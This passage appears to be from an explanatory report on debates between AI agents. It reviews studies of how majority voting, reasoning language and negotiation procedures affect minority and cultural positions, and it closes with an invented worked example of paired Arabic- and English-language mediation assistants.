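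A private vote also preserves minority positions that the discussion might erase. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) reports that three-agent debates ended in a two-to-one split in 39.1% of cases, and that the minority was right in 25.5% of those. Following the majority therefore discarded a correct answer in about 10% of all cases. Asking a language model to decide when to overrule the majority made the results worse. On a moral question, reporting both positions is safer than choosing a winner.

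The report should use the minority's own words where possible. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that summaries written by language models under-represent minority views and depend on the order of the contributions.

Only indirect evidence supports setting the language in which agents reason. Li and colleagues found that the reasoning language affected some models' moral verdicts more than the input language did, but they tested models one at a time. For the siblings, each assistant should reason in its own user's language, because making both reason in English could remove differences before the conversation starts. Another option for policy discussions is to run each perspective on a different backbone model, which significantly reduced artificial consensus in both scenarios tested in *Preserving Disagreement* (2026).

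### Two methods for cultural disagreements

*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate helps models apply the etiquette of 75 countries. Two small models received a story, the country where it took place and the relevant social rule. Each decided whether the behaviour in the story followed the rule, broke it or did neither, then commented on the other's decision and answered again. A larger model settled any remaining disagreement.

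Debate between two small models raised average accuracy from about 67% to 76.3%. Both models were right in 29.5% of cases before they exchanged comments and 63.7% afterwards. The larger model scored 79.2% when it answered alone, so debate was usually not the most accurate option. But debate was slightly fairer, with accuracy for the different cultural groups averaging 97.2% of that for English-speaking countries, compared with 96.4% for the larger model alone.

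This method can preserve differences between countries, because the right answer depends on the country's rule, but it does not preserve differences between the agents. Every story has one correct label, so the test rewards agreement on that label and cannot represent people in one country who disagree about the rule itself.

In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to build compromise into the negotiation procedure. They trained eight agents, each representing a different country, on answers derived from the World Values Survey, and collected 457 contentious topics. They tested seven of the 28 possible pairs of countries.

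Each agent begins with several principles from its culture. In every round, it proposes a new principle and is scored on staying close to its original position, being acceptable to the other agent and not repeating itself. The first two criteria count equally, and the third counts less. The software then calculates how much weight each agent should give to its principles so that neither could do better by changing its weights alone. The negotiation ends when neither agent can find a better proposal.

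| Method | Acceptance by the other side | Original values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | 83.9% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary debate | 41.0% | 50.0% |
| Each agent revises its answer alone | 38.9% | 50.0% |

Acceptance depends on how predictable each agent finds the other's answers. Under the published formula, a high score would mean that most of the original gap remained, so the figures presumably show the share of the gap that closed. The second measure is the share of Schwartz's ten values on which an agent's final answer matched its first.

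In the example the researchers plotted, ordinary debate between the American and Thai agents moved towards the American position, while negotiation ended roughly halfway. They attribute the movement in debate to Western bias from the models' training. The experiment compared cultures, not languages, so it cannot show that English caused the movement.

Negotiation preserved more of each side's values than debate did, but agents still changed more than four of the ten values on average. Its higher acceptance is less surprising than it looks, because the procedure rewards agents for proposals that resemble the other side's. Its most useful output may be the final list of weighted principles, which shows where the two sides still differ. Training on the negotiations brought the two agents that were compared closer together by changing their values, and both became more traditional.

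### A worked decision

Suppose a family mediation service tests pairs of assistants, one working in Arabic and one in English, on 200 disputes like the siblings'. A higher score means the assistant gave more weight to the parent's own wishes. The numbers are invented.

| | Arabic-language assistants | English-language assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs, before → after | 40 → 60 | 70 → 66 |
| Change in single-language pairs | +5 | −1 |
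| Net movement | +15 | −3 |

The gap has fallen by 24 points, from 30 to 6. The single-language pairs account for 6 of those points, and most of the other 18 come from changes in the Arabic assistant. The team first repeats the private tests, checks a sample of the translations and confirms that both assistants still give the same facts and respect the same limits. If a warning about medicines is missing in one language, the team should fix that first, even if the assistants agree closely.

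Next, the team looks for the cause. When the Arabic-language assistants read their partners' messages in Arabic translation, they still move a net 14 points, so reading English matters little. When they see only the English-language assistant's recommendation, once, unattributed and without reasons, they move 9 points, so more than half of the movement occurs without any argument. The same test moves the English-language assistants only 2 points, which suggests that they hold their positions more firmly.

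The team now has each assistant write and save its advice before reading anything from its partner. The assistant then receives its partner's facts and reasons, but no recommendation, and has to name the fact or reason behind any change to its advice. Each assistant keeps reasoning in its own user's language. The final advice includes both original positions if the assistants still disagree.

On a second set of disputes, the gap falls from 30 points to 19 overall. In the disputes where one assistant had information the other lacked, the gap falls to 8. When the team removes that information, most of the change disappears. The team can accept the agreement in those cases, even if the result is closer to the original English advice, because the new information caused it.

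In the remaining disputes, the assistants have the same facts but rank family duty and the parent's wishes differently. The service can give the brother and sister both rankings in both languages, with the same facts and limits, and let the family choose. It should not keep running the conversation until the assistants agree.
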